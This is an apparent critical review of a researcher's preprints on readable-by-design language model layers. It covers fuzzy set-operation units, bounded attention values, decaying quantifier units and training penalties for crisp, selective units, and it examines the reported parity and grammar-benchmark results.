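By the same identity, flipping the sign of B's row in a trained pair and swapping the two write columns leaves the layer's function unchanged, but the output labelled an intersection in the code becomes a difference. For example, if A detects quotations, "quotation but not heading" is the difference when B detects headings and the intersection when B detects the absence of a heading. Training gives no reason to expect one arrangement over the other. Whether a unit's name includes "not" therefore depends on what a person decides to call B, and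 can't be determined from the formula alone.

### The parity experiment

To find out whether set operations help a network compute, Oskin used parity, the task of deciding whether an odd number of bits are on. Two-bit parity is the exclusive "or", which is again the sum of two set differences:

| a | b | a but not b | b but not a | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
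| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two operand pairs with their roles reversed provide both differences, and the write columns add them. Parity gets harder with more bits because changing any single bit changes the answer. If the bits are coded as 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, parity is their product, so it should suit units that multiply.

The test networks had no attention. Each one mapped the bits to a vector of 128 numbers, passed it through one to four feed-forward layers, and read off the answer. Every layer contained only one type of unit, with no GELU units alongside the set operations. Oskin tried sizes from 1 to 12 bits and counted a size as solved if the best accuracy, averaged over the random seeds, was at least 75% (guessing gives 50%). The table shows the largest size solved with a hidden width of 256 and five seeds.

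| Type of unit | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC-FFN | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Sigmoid-bilinear | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| GELU | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Raw bilinear | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

The advantage of set operations is largest with one layer and mostly disappears by the third. In a separate one-layer test, NC-FFN solved 8 bits at every width from 16 to 256. GELU solved 6 at most widths and never more than 7, so NC-FFN at width 16 did better than GELU at width 256.

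Raw bilinear units improve with depth because each added layer doubles the number of factors the network can multiply together. One layer multiplies two weighted sums, so its output is a quadratic function of its input. A second layer multiplies quadratics, which gives products of up to four factors. The scores for one and two layers, 2 and 4, match these limits exactly. Oskin attributes the poor one-layer score to unbounded products that become unstable when the network adds them up. A simpler explanation is that a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic, so extra width cannot help.

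The GELU scores are more puzzling than Oskin allows. The preprint states that units based on sums need exponentially many thresholds for parity, but a number of ReLU units equal to the number of bits is enough if the units have biases. For three bits, let s be the number of bits that are on. Then

s − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 as s goes from 0 to 3. Each extra bit needs one more unit, and GELU units can approximate ReLUs as closely as necessary. With suitable biases, even a layer of 16 units could represent 12-bit parity. The experiment therefore measures what training finds in a fixed number of steps, and it says little about what each type of unit is able to represent.

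That also matters for the comparison between NC-FFN and sigmoid-bilinear units, the only one that isolates the built-in complement. NC-FFN leads by one bit with a single layer. Both types drop from 8 bits to 7 when a third layer is added. Since the extra layer could add nothing to the vector, training difficulties alone can lower the result by one bit. The one-layer lead did appear at all five widths that Oskin tried, which favours the complement. Oskin calls the margin modest and credits most of the benefit to multiplication and bounding, which the two types share.

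In a follow-up, Oskin tracked how the units changed during 15 training runs on parity with 7 to 9 bits. The share of units that used both operands in a logical operation was 0.6% before accuracy jumped and 47.5% at the jump. So training does use the second operand on a task that rewards products. But in the June language model, the corresponding signal weakened during training.

### Bounding what an attention head detects

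The NC-FFN doesn't change attention. A head's weights on tokens are fairly easy to inspect, since one can plot them over a sentence. The values it averages are harder to read because they have no fixed scale or zero point. In July, *Legible-by-Construction* extended the set operations to these values in two forms.

The membership form applies a sigmoid to each of the 64 numbers in a head's value vector and changes nothing else. Each number can then serve as a membership, such as the degree to which a token refers to a person. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their memberships are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The weighted average is 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.52. This average doesn't show how the feature was spread across the tokens, since three tokens with a membership of 0.52 each would give the same result.

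The Boolean form splits the 64 numbers into 32 values of A and 32 values of B, then replaces them with 32 intersections and 32 differences, so the head needs no extra weights. The head combines A and B at each token before it averages over tokens, and this order affects the result. Suppose one token has A = 1 and B = 0, another has A = 0 and B = 1, and the head weights them equally. No token has both features, so the average of AB is 0. If the head averaged first and multiplied afterwards, it would return 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Boolean form can therefore detect a plural noun if one token is both plural and a noun, but it cannot detect a plural word in one place and a noun in another.

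In both forms, the matrix that turns the collected values into an addition to the token's vector is unconstrained. *Legible-by-Construction* presents constraining what a head detects but not what it writes as the central design choice.

### Why tying the write to the vocabulary failed

Oskin first tried the opposite arrangement, in which a head could write only in terms of the model's token vectors. This would make its output readable by definition, since everything it added would translate directly into words. But the values stopped varying with the text, and the heads wrote the same thing everywhere.

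Oskin's explanation is that the tie gave training a shortcut. Some tokens, such as "the" and the comma, are common in any text, so a model can reduce its error by raising their scores at every position. A head tied to the vocabulary can do this with a constant output that ignores the context. Such a head is readable, since it always promotes the same common words, but it detects nothing. When the write is free, a constant output has a less direct path to the word scores. The explanation is plausible, but Oskin does not test it by removing the shortcut while keeping the tie.

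### What the bounded heads detected

A channel is one of the 64 numbers in a head's value vector. *Legible-by-Construction* counts a channel as selective if it is crisp and varies with the input. According to the abstract, 44% to 62% of channels were selective across five designs. The lowest share in the full results is 38%, because some combinations of training pressures left many Boolean channels constant.

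Only about half of the selective channels were easy to name. One of these responded to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "everyone", "users" and "politicians". The rest were polysemantic, like one that responded to "regardless", "going", "the" and "not".

When Oskin combined Boolean attention with feed-forward layers containing set operations, the share of selective channels fell to between 30% and 35%, from 60% in the best model with Boolean attention throughout. About two-thirds of the channels became constant, mostly in the early layers. Oskin interprets this as the feed-forward layers taking over the early, local work from attention, but the measurements would also fit a model whose early attention had become less useful.

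Bounding the values has another drawback, which Oskin measured in September. A sigmoid returns 0.5 when its input is 0, so a channel that detects nothing still contributes 0.5 at every token. Oskin wrote a detector for a chosen token into individual channels and compared the value each channel collected with and without that token. In an ordinary model, the channel collected 0.38 with the token and −0.06 without it. In a model with bounded values, the figures were 0.524 and 0.485, a difference of only 0.04.

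A bounded value can separate presence from absence sharply, but a sigmoid alone does not ensure this. In the model built entirely from set operations, Oskin adjusted the scale and threshold of the detector so that its values reached the ends of the range, which raised the ratio between the two cases from at most 1.45 to 901.

### One author and one size of model

Oskin designed these layers, trained the models and chose the measures of readability, so a mistake in any of those steps could affect all four preprints. The language models have about 125 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems, and all were trained on the same collection of web text. In June and July, each configuration had a single training run.

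The September preprint reports eight runs of a model in which set operations replace every GELU unit. All eight trained successfully. But that model also has Boolean attention and an additional training objective, so the spread among its runs does not show how much the earlier results would vary.

In June, Oskin compared NC-FFN with bilinear and sigmoid-bilinear units only on parity. The language models had GELU units as their baseline, so if an NC-FFN language model turns out to be more readable, the cause could be the complement, which represents negation, or it could be the multiplication or the sigmoid.

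The September results suggest that the improvement came from the sigmoid. Oskin found that the inputs of a plain sigmoid unit, with one operand and no set operation, were as easy to identify from its weights as those of an operand pair. Softplus units did equally well. Softplus is unbounded, but like the sigmoid it returns a larger value whenever its input is larger. Oskin therefore attributes the improvement to this property, and describes the value of the second operand as narrow. A language model with sigmoid-bilinear units and the same number of parameters would test the complement more directly, especially if another group trained it.

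## Adding quantifiers over the sequence

In "neither quick nor easy", "nor" is predictable because "neither" came two tokens earlier. An intersection or difference computed at "quick" can use the earlier "neither" only if something has already copied information about it to that position. Oskin therefore added units in the June preprint that compute graded versions of "some recent token had A" and "a large share of recent tokens had A".

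Attention can supply the same information. In September, Oskin built an attention head by hand to mark that a chosen token had occurred, and a unit two layers above it to read the mark. Together they made an edit take effect only where that token had appeared earlier in the text.

Oskin's stated reason for adding quantifiers is that the NC-FFN model did worse on grammar than the GELU baseline, partly because its set operations act on only one token at a time. But GELU units also act on one token at a time, and both models have the same attention, so this limit applies to both. Oskin also attributes the gap to an operand pair providing fewer separate features than two GELU units, which is at least a difference between the models.

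### "Most", "some" and "all"

*A computational approach to fuzzy quantifiers in natural languages* (Zadeh, 1983) extends fuzzy sets to words such as "most" and "few". It treats "most" as a fuzzy set of proportions. For example, membership in "most" might be 0 for proportions up to 0.3, rise linearly to 1 at 0.8, and stay at 1 above that. To find how true it is that most basketball players are tall, one averages the players' memberships in "tall" and finds the membership of that average in "most". An average of 0.7 makes the statement true to degree 0.8.

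Ronald Yager proposed a different method in the 1980s, the ordered weighted average. It sorts the memberships from largest to smallest and gives each rank a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Putting all the weight on the first rank gives the maximum, which corresponds to "some", and putting it all on the last rank gives the minimum, which corresponds to "all". Equal weights give the ordinary average. For "most", the weight of rank i among n items is the membership of i/n in "most" minus that of (i − 1)/n. With five players and the definition above, the weights are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so the tallest and shortest players have no effect.

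*Choquet-Based Fuzzy Rough Sets* (2022) compares the two methods on the basketball example and notes that they agree when every membership is 0 or 1. If three of the five players are tall and two are not, both methods give 0.6. They can disagree when memberships are graded. If all five players are tall to degree 0.8, Zadeh's method makes "most players are tall" fully true, because it treats them like four tall players out of five. Yager's method gives 0.8, because a weighted average of identical values equals that value.

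A network that learns through a quantifier also needs a useful training signal from it. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) points out that the maximum passes this signal only to the largest input. This can be reasonable for "some", because it strengthens the most promising case. The minimum passes the signal only to the smallest input, which is riskier for "all". If the rule is that all ravens are black and someone has painted one red, training concentrates on that raven and pushes the network to misclassify it.

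*Logic Tensor Networks* includes smoother alternatives that spread the signal over every input. For memberships u₁ to uₙ and a number p of at least 1, they are:

some = ((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

all = 1 − (((1 − u₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − uₙ)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) describes p as controlling strictness. At p = 1, both formulas give the average. As p grows, "some" approaches the maximum and "all" approaches the minimum. For memberships of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, p = 2 gives 0.60 for "some" and 0.52 for "all". *sLTN* (2026), a software version of the framework, uses p = 2 by default and offers the true maximum and minimum for debugging and evaluation.

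The smooth "some" has a drawback for text. At p = 2, it returns only 0.1 when one item in a hundred has a membership of 1 and the rest have 0. In a language model, the list grows with every token, so a single clear occurrence would count for less as the text went on.

### Two operators that forget

Oskin uses a true maximum and a moving average. A quantifier unit has one read row and applies a sigmoid to its weighted sum, which gives a membership M at each token. Two operators then combine this membership with earlier ones:

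some recent token: Eₜ = max(Mₜ, γEₜ₋₁)

share of recent tokens: Pₜ = (1 − λ)Mₜ + λPₜ₋₁

The decay rates γ and λ lie between 0 and 1, and a higher rate means slower forgetting. The layer adds E and P to the token's vector through their own write columns, which start at zero like those of the operand pairs.

Suppose M detects comparatives in the phrase "a bigger house than ours". The table compares operators that have a decay rate of 0.6 with operators that have no decay.

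| Token | M | E with γ = 0.6 | E with γ = 1 | P with λ = 0.6 | Average of M so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bigger | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| house | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| than | 0 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| ours | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

E is 0.54 at "house", although "house" itself is hardly a comparative. The model predicts the next word from this position, so this value could help it predict "than". P responds less to a single word, and only a run of comparatives would bring it close to 0.9.

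Expanding the recursion shows that E is the largest of Mₜ, γMₜ₋₁, γ²Mₜ₋₂ and so on. If a token k steps back is "recent" to degree γᵏ, then E is the degree to which "some token is recent and had A" is true, with the product as "and" and the maximum as "some". P is a weighted average whose weights, for λ = 0.6, are 0.4, 0.24, 0.14 and so on. An attention head with bounded values would compute the same average if its weights on earlier tokens decreased at that rate.

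E mixes recency with membership, which makes it harder to interpret. A value of 0.54 can mean that the previous token was clearly a comparative or that the current token has about half membership in the set of comparatives. Naming the unit therefore requires looking at M as well.

### The limit without forgetting

Oskin describes γ = 1 as a cumulative maximum and λ = 1 as a cumulative mean. The first description is correct, but the second does not match the formula. With λ = 1, it becomes

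Pₜ = 0 × Mₜ + 1 × Pₜ₋₁ = Pₜ₋₁

so P stays at its starting value and ignores the text. In the example it would be 0 at every token, while the true average ends at 0.22. A cumulative mean needs weights that change with the position t:

Pₜ = Mₜ/t + (1 − 1/t)Pₜ₋₁

Oskin's code may do this, in which case only the written formula is wrong. Whether it does matters because one of the three quantifier models Oskin trained keeps both rates fixed at 1, to test quantifiers without forgetting. If the code follows the printed formula, half of that model's quantifier outputs are constants. Comparing it with a model that learns its decay rates would then measure both the effect of forgetting and the effect of letting those outputs vary.

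### How long the units remember

The other two models start with γ and λ near 0.99 and learn a separate value for each unit. Oskin converts these values to half-lives. If no new membership exceeds the old one, E is multiplied by γ at each token, so after n tokens it is γⁿ times its original value. It has halved when γⁿ = 0.5. Taking logarithms gives n ln γ = ln 0.5, so

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln γ

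At γ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 tokens. After training, the median half-life for E was 1.52 tokens (γ of about 0.63), and 88.5% of the units had a half-life below two tokens. The median for P was 1.32 tokens. Half-lives were longest in the middle layers, at about 1.7 tokens, and were between 1.2 and 1.4 tokens in the first layer and the last four.

None of the 1,536 units kept a γ above 0.97, which would mean a half-life of at least 23 tokens. The highest γ was 0.963, a half-life of 18 tokens, so Oskin slightly overstates the result in saying that every unit forgets within a few tokens. But only 0.07% of the units had a γ above 0.90.

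According to Oskin, training matched the decay to the distance between a word and the grammatical partner it predicts. Training could also have shortened the memory simply because an output that hardly changes does little for prediction. With γ at 0.99, E stays close to the highest membership of the past few dozen tokens, so for many features it would hardly change from one token to the next. Attention was also available to handle longer distances.

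Oskin likens the decay to the forget gate of a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time and carries a state forward. But a forget gate can respond to the text being processed, whereas γ is the same for every text once training ends, so a quantifier unit can't keep "neither" until "nor" appears and then drop it.

### Four licensing detectors

In linguistics, one word licenses another if it makes the other grammatically possible. A comparative such as "taller" licenses "than". Oskin describes four quantifier units in layer 9 that respond to a licensing word and promote the word it licenses.

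| Words the unit responds to | Word it promotes | Example | Membership at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| comparatives, such as "more" and "rather" | than | rather than | 0.95 |
| passive participles, such as "made" and "caused" | by | made by | 0.72 |
| verbs of motion or change, such as "turning" and "put" | into | turning them into | 0.84 |
| "neither" and "either" | nor, or | neither quick nor | 0.57 |

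The comparative unit shows why naming a unit from its output alone is risky. Its write column points towards "than", which suggests a detector for that word, but its average membership is only 0.05 on "than", compared with between 0.55 and 0.64 on "more" and "less". All four detectors appeared in both models with learned decay, which were trained separately, so they are probably not accidents of a single run.

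Memory matters less in these examples than Oskin suggests. A language model predicts each word from the position before it, so it predicts the "than" in "rather than" at "rather". E equals the current membership at that position, 0.95, so an ordinary sigmoid unit would do just as well.

"Neither quick nor" does need memory. The model predicts "nor" at "quick", where the median γ has reduced the membership of 0.57 from "neither" to 0.57 × 0.63 = 0.36. The shorter half-lives typical of layer 9 would make it slightly less. The remembered value also survives only if the membership of "quick" itself is lower, because the maximum discards the smaller value. For "turning them into", the remaining signal is higher, at 0.53.

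Oskin takes the match between a half-life of about 1.5 tokens and distances of one or two tokens as a sign that the decay has become tuned to licensing. But the half-life is a median over all the units, most of them unnamed, and the distances come from four examples inspected by hand. The preprint does not give the half-lives of the four detectors. It also reports no ablation of the detectors, so we don't know whether the model relies on them.

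By a broader automated measure, 62.5% of the membership units in the last layer promote a nameable group of words. This measure covers only what a unit promotes, which can be quite different from what the unit detects, as in the case of the "than" unit.

Later models predicted "than" without quantifiers. In July, Oskin trained a model whose feed-forward layers had only intersections, differences and a GELU component, and gave it the text "The cat is much bigger". The three largest contributions to the prediction "than" came from a feed-forward unit that responds to "longer" and "more", an attention head that reads "bigger", and another feed-forward unit that responds to "more", "less" and "weaker". A GELU model of the same size also had units that respond to comparatives, but it spread the prediction over about 1,200 components, compared with about 15 in Oskin's model. Licensing of this kind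 evidently doesn't depend on a quantifier, although one may make it easier to find.

### What happened to the grammar scores

The table gives the June results after one and two passes through the training data. The gate in the last model is a learned number for each layer that scales the output of all the quantifiers in that layer.

| Model | BLiMP, first pass | BLiMP, second pass | LAMBADA, first pass | LAMBADA, second pass |
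|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU baseline | 0.807 | 0.823 | 0.254 | 0.275 |
| NC-FFN without quantifiers | 0.788 | 0.790 | 0.262 | 0.273 |
| Quantifiers that never forget | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.254 | 0.271 |
| Quantifiers with learned decay | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Learned decay and a gate | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.271 | 0.264 |

After the first pass, the model with learned decay and a gate matched the baseline on grammar. After the second, it was 0.013 behind, compared with 0.033 for NC-FFN without quantifiers. The four set-operation models ranked in the same order after both passes, but the second pass continued the same training runs, so it is not an independent repetition.

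Forgetting accounts for only part of the rise in grammar scores (BLiMP), although Oskin concludes that it closes the grammar gap. After the first pass, adding quantifiers that never forget raised BLiMP by 0.007, learned decay added 0.005, and the gate added 0.010. After the second pass, the same three changes added 0.003, 0.007 and 0.010. The gate added the most both times, even though it lets the model represent nothing new, since the write columns could absorb the same scaling. Either the gate makes training easier, or a difference of 0.010 is small enough to arise by chance. The LAMBADA scores are evidence for chance, since the gated model had the best score after the first pass and the worst after the second.

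The July results also suggest caution. *Legible-by-Construction* reports twelve models that combine these quantifiers with Boolean attention and differ only in their share of set operations and their training pressures. After one pass, their BLiMP scores ranged from 0.798 to 0.816, which is about as wide as the gap the quantifiers were meant to close. Two of them were trained for a second pass and scored 0.809 and 0.793, against 0.823 for the baseline. Oskin claims neither a gain nor a loss because each configuration had only one run, as in June.

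Even a real improvement might not come from memory. Oskin kept the total number of parameters fixed, so the quantifier units replaced other units, and each added a new standalone feature, M. If NC-FFN had too few such features, these could have helped on their own. A model with γ and λ fixed at 0 would test this, because E and P would then both equal M and nothing would carry over from earlier tokens. None of the three quantifier models fixes both at 0.

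It's also unclear which kinds of grammar improved. BLiMP averages 67 subtasks, so the rise from 0.788 to 0.810 could come from gains of 0.3 on five of them, whether or not those five involve licensing. Oskin says the natural next step is to break the score down by subtask. Some of the licensing subtasks test words like "ever", which usually need a negative word or something similar earlier in the sentence, but none of the four detectors promotes such words.

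The short memory is another reason to doubt that the quantifiers repaired grammar over longer distances. In "Nobody who has read the report would ever say that", the model has to predict "ever" six tokens after "nobody". With the median γ, a membership of 1 at "nobody" would have fallen to 0.06 by then. Several layers could relay the signal further, since a quantifier unit can take a lower one's output as input, but Oskin has not tested whether they do.

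For some constructions, a longer memory wouldn't be enough. Oskin notes that the quantifiers track one feature at a time and do not represent relations between words. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys". By the time the model reaches "cabinet", a detector for plural nouns has faded from 1 to 0.25, while a detector for singular nouns has just reached 1, so the stronger signal favours "is". The model needs attention to identify "keys" as the subject and choose "are".

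## Training the units so that they stay readable

Oskin's set-operation units have a logical formula from the start, but ordinary training does little to make their operands readable. *Legible-by-Construction* reports that in feed-forward layers trained without extra penalties, about half of the operand values lay within 0.1 of 0 or 1, and at most 1% of the operands were selective, meaning crisp and also responsive to the text. Oskin therefore added penalties to the training objective. Some of them produced operands that were crisp but never changed, so Oskin added further terms to keep the operands responsive.

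### The learning signal in a set operation

Gradient descent changes each weight according to how strongly that weight affects the error. A weight in A's read row affects the error only through the sigmoid and the multiplication, and both can weaken its effect. The slope of the sigmoid at a membership A is A(1 − A). The intersection AB therefore changes at the rate A(1 − A)·B with respect to A's weighted sum, and at the rate A·B(1 − B) with respect to B's.

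| A | B | Signal to A | Signal to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.019 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

The signal is about 300 times weaker when both operands are near 0 than when both are near 0.5, so a unit that is off for every text has little chance of turning back on. Oskin trains with AdamW, an optimizer that partly offsets this effect by dividing each adjustment by the recent size of that weight's gradients.

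For the pair as a whole, B's signal also depends on the difference between the two write columns, so B learns only at tokens where A is active, and only once the columns differ. In the deeper layers for which Oskin gives June figures, A averaged between 0.03 and 0.08, while B stayed between 0.50 and 0.51. This is close to B's starting value, perhaps partly because its signal is weak. In the June models with quantifiers, one operand barely varied in 43% to 49% of the pairs.

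### How the fuzzy operators compare

The other fuzzy operators also have difficulties. Van Krieken and colleagues worked out how a small change in the input *a* changes the result for each fuzzy "and".

| Operator | Effect of a on "a and b" | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1 if a is the smaller, otherwise 0 | Only one input learns at a time |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if a + b is above 1, otherwise 0 | No signal for half of all input pairs |
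| Product | b | Weak signal when b is small |

With the minimum, moving a value from 0.499 to 0.501 can reverse the direction of training. When van Krieken and colleagues tried to make "(a or b) and (not a or c)" true by gradient ascent, the search failed from about 11% of starting points. With the Łukasiewicz operator, the chance of getting any training signal from n random inputs is 1/n!, or 1 in 120 for five inputs. The product a times b passes some signal to a unless b is exactly 0, but the signal is weakest when both inputs are false, which is when the conjunction is furthest from true. In a long chain of products, the signal can shrink at every step.

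No family of operators was clearly best in their experiments. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 1% of the labels plus logical rules, such as "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit". Without the rules, accuracy was 95.2%. When they took all the operators from one family, accuracy was 96.5% with the product, 95.3% with the minimum and 94.9% with Łukasiewicz, although they gave the rules ten times as much weight in the product run. In a task about digits that add up to nine, they varied only the operators for "and" and "or", and accuracy was 97.0% with Łukasiewicz and 20.3% with the product.

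These rules are part of the training objective, so training always pushes the truth value of a known formula up. A hidden unit has no such target, and its value may need to go down as well as up. The derivatives still apply to Oskin's units, but the ranking of the operators may not.

Oskin cites this work as showing that gradient descent tends to soften crisp operators. But a vanishing signal would leave a crisp operand unchanged, so something else must cause the softening. A likelier cause is that, as Oskin suggests, predicting ordinary text gives little reward for combining two operands.

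The evidence for softening is also modest. In the first layer of the June model, the average of AB fell from 0.195 to 0.087 over two passes through the data, but it would also fall if the operands stayed crisp and became active less often. In one of the quantifier models, a direct measure of operand crispness fell from 0.53 to 0.48 during the first pass.

### Sparsity and crispness

To measure readability, Oskin records an operand's values on unseen text. The operand counts as crisp if more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1. A crisp operand is selective if the variance of its values is at least 0.003, and constant if the variance is lower. Oskin calls all other operands "fuzzy". *Legible-by-Construction* defines "constant" more broadly, to include an operand stuck at 0.5.

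Two penalties push operands towards the selective state. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the value v, so it pushes every value towards 0. The crispness penalty is proportional to v(1 − v), which peaks at 0.25 when v = 0.5 and falls to 0 at v = 0 and v = 1, so it pushes values below 0.5 down and values above 0.5 up.

Oskin argues that a sparsity penalty works only on bounded values. With an ordinary unit, the network could halve the value and double the write column, which would reduce the penalty without changing the output. The sigmoid makes this harder but does not rule it out. Weighted sums of −2 and −4 give memberships of 0.119 and 0.018. Subtracting 3 from both sums gives 0.0067 and 0.0009, almost the same pattern at about a twentieth of the size, and scaling up the write column can make up the difference. Both penalties then fall, because v(1 − v) is nearly equal to v when v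 is small. Weight decay, which is standard in Oskin's training, limits this rescaling by discouraging large weights.

The penalties have to act on the operands A and B separately. When Oskin applied a sparsity penalty to the combined outputs of the feed-forward units, 51% of the operand values were crisp, compared with 50% without a penalty.

### Single memberships and conjunctions

*Legible-by-Construction* compares the two pressures in attention. The table covers models whose heads all have bounded values, either as single memberships or in the Boolean form, which computes intersections and differences.

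| Form | Pressure | Crisp operand values | Operand values above 0.9 | Selective channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Sparsity | 74% | 3.3% | 44% |
| Membership | Crispness | 74% | 5.3% | 46% |
| Membership | Both | 81% | 0.1% | 59% |
| Boolean | Sparsity | 32% | 2.2% | 60% |
| Boolean | Crispness | 53% | 12.1% | 56% |
| Boolean | Both | 63% | 0.9% | 54% |

For single memberships, Oskin recommends combining a sparsity pressure, which restricts a channel to a limited set of tokens, with a crispness pressure, which makes it decisive on those tokens. Combining them has a clear advantage only when every head is bounded. With half the heads bounded, 58% of channels were selective under sparsity alone and 57% under both pressures.

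For conjunctions, Oskin recommends crispness alone, because an intersection is already sparse. If A and B are each fully on at 10% of tokens, independently, their intersection is on at 1% of tokens. Its variance is 0.0099, which is high enough to count as selective. If sparsity reduces each operand to 5%, the intersection is on at only 0.25% of tokens, and its variance falls to 0.0025, which counts as constant. Across the three Boolean designs, 12% to 19% of operand values were above 0.9 under crispness alone, compared with 0.2% to 0.9% when sparsity pressure was added.

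This argument does not apply to set differences, since A(1 − B) approaches A as B falls to 0. But in one design 58% of the outputs were constant under both pressures. Only half the outputs are intersections, so some of the differences must also have become constant.

The recommendation for conjunctions also depends on the measure. Sparsity alone gave the most selective outputs in all three Boolean designs, 60% to 62%, against 44% to 56% for crispness alone. Oskin prefers crispness because a reader has to name the operands, and sparsity left only about a third of their values crisp. An output can be crisp even when its operands are not. For example, two memberships of 0.3 have an intersection of 0.09, which is within 0.1 of 0.

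The feed-forward results are mixed too. The share of operands that were selective was lower under both pressures than under crispness alone (13% against 25%) when set operations had a quarter of the layer's budget, but higher (15% against 11%) when they had half.

### How a constant satisfies the crispness penalty

Even crispness alone can leave an operand constant. Let μ be the operand's average value and E an average over tokens. The average crispness penalty, leaving out its fixed weight, is

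E[v(1 − v)] = E[v] − E[v²]

The variance is E[v²] − μ², so E[v²] equals μ² plus the variance. Substituting this gives

E[v(1 − v)] = μ(1 − μ) − variance

| Operand | μ(1 − μ) | Variance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 20% of tokens, 0 elsewhere | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.9 at 20% of tokens, 0.1 elsewhere | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 everywhere | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
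| 0 everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect detector and an operand that is always 0 both have a penalty of 0. A good but imperfect detector has a higher penalty than an operand stuck at 0.02, which detects nothing.

For a fixed average, more variation lowers the crispness penalty, because the variance has a minus sign in the identity, although Oskin calls the penalty a "variance-minimizer". Operands become constant because the penalty also falls when the average moves to 0 or 1, where no variation is possible. An operand that ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 loses the distinctions between its values, because the penalty pushes them all towards 0. If the range is 0.2 to 0.8, the penalty pushes the values apart and makes the operand a sharper detector.

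Oskin observed such a collapse in a twelve-layer model with Boolean attention and set operations in the feed-forward layers. Under crispness pressure, only 2% of the feed-forward operands were selective, and most were constant. The selective share in attention was 20%, compared with 27% in the same model without pressure on the feed-forward operands, and perplexity on LAMBADA was 240 instead of 153.

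The collapse does not always happen. In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin applied crispness at the same strength to feed-forward layers that also contained quantifiers. Between 11% and 25% of the operands were selective, and LAMBADA accuracy stayed close to the baseline.

### A floor under the variance

Oskin's repair adds a penalty for operands that vary too little. For each operand it is proportional to

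max(0, 1 − variance/0.003)

The term's value is 1 for an operand that never changes, 0.5 for one with a variance of 0.0015, and 0 for any variance of at least 0.003. Training has to include the term from the first step because a saturated operand recovers slowly.

Oskin says that the floor doesn't affect rare features. For example, a detector that is on at 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.0099, which is above the threshold. But even a perfect detector has to be on at about 0.3% of tokens to reach the threshold. A detector for a surname that appears once in a thousand tokens would have a variance of 0.001, so the floor would push it to respond to other tokens as well.

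| Where the floor applies | Selective feed-forward operands | Selective attention operands |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2% | 20% |
| Feed-forward layers | 23% | 34% |
| Attention | 8% | 49% |
| Both | 25% | 45% |

With both floors, perplexity fell from 240 to 144 on LAMBADA and from 23.2 to 20.1 on unseen text. Each configuration had only one run, and three of Oskin's eight GELU runs went wrong even without these penalties, so the run at 23.2 could have been a similar failure. However, adding a floor to only one part of the model also lowered perplexity on unseen text to about 20.4, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

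The rise in selective operands is weaker evidence of readability than it may seem, because the floor uses the selectivity test as a training objective. An operand can meet that objective by responding to any mixture of tokens, even one that nobody could name.

### A learned gate between logic and GELU

Even with both floors, three-quarters of the feed-forward operands were not selective. Oskin's highest figure came from a further change. Instead of reserving part of the layer for GELU units, the model learns a blend for each unit:

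output = α × (set operation) + (1 − α) × GELU(z)

Here z is a weighted sum that the unit already computes, and the gate α is the sigmoid of a learned number θ. Every gate starts at about 0.9. A penalty on 1 − α discourages use of the GELU part, and the penalty is larger for units with longer write columns.

| Tax | Average α | Lowest α | Units with α above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0% |
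| 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 9.2% |
| Rising from 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 19.7% |

No unit became a pure GELU unit, and Oskin concludes that "the model wants the legible operators", but the averages of α suggest the opposite. They fell from 0.9 to 0.51 without a tax, and ended below 0.9 even with the strongest tax. Weight decay may also explain why there were no pure GELU units. If it acts on θ, it pulls θ towards 0 and α towards 0.5, which is close to the untaxed average.

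The blend makes the units harder to name. Suppose A = 0.8, computed from the sum z = 1.39, and B = 0.3. The intersection is 0.24 and GELU(z) is 1.28. At the average gate of 0.81, the set operation contributes 0.19 and the GELU part 0.24, if the layer adds them directly. More than half of the unit's output would depend on A alone, although the unit is named "A and B". Oskin says that the set operations carry 87% of the computation that matters, but this figure appears to be an average of α weighted by the lengths of the write columns, which doesn't account for GELU's larger values.

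### What the 78% counts

With the rising tax, 78% of the feed-forward operands were selective and 11% were constant. In attention, 50% were selective. Oskin warns that many operands sit just above the variance threshold, so a small drift can change these shares by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. The 78% figure seems fairly stable, since the average over three late checkpoints was 78.7%.

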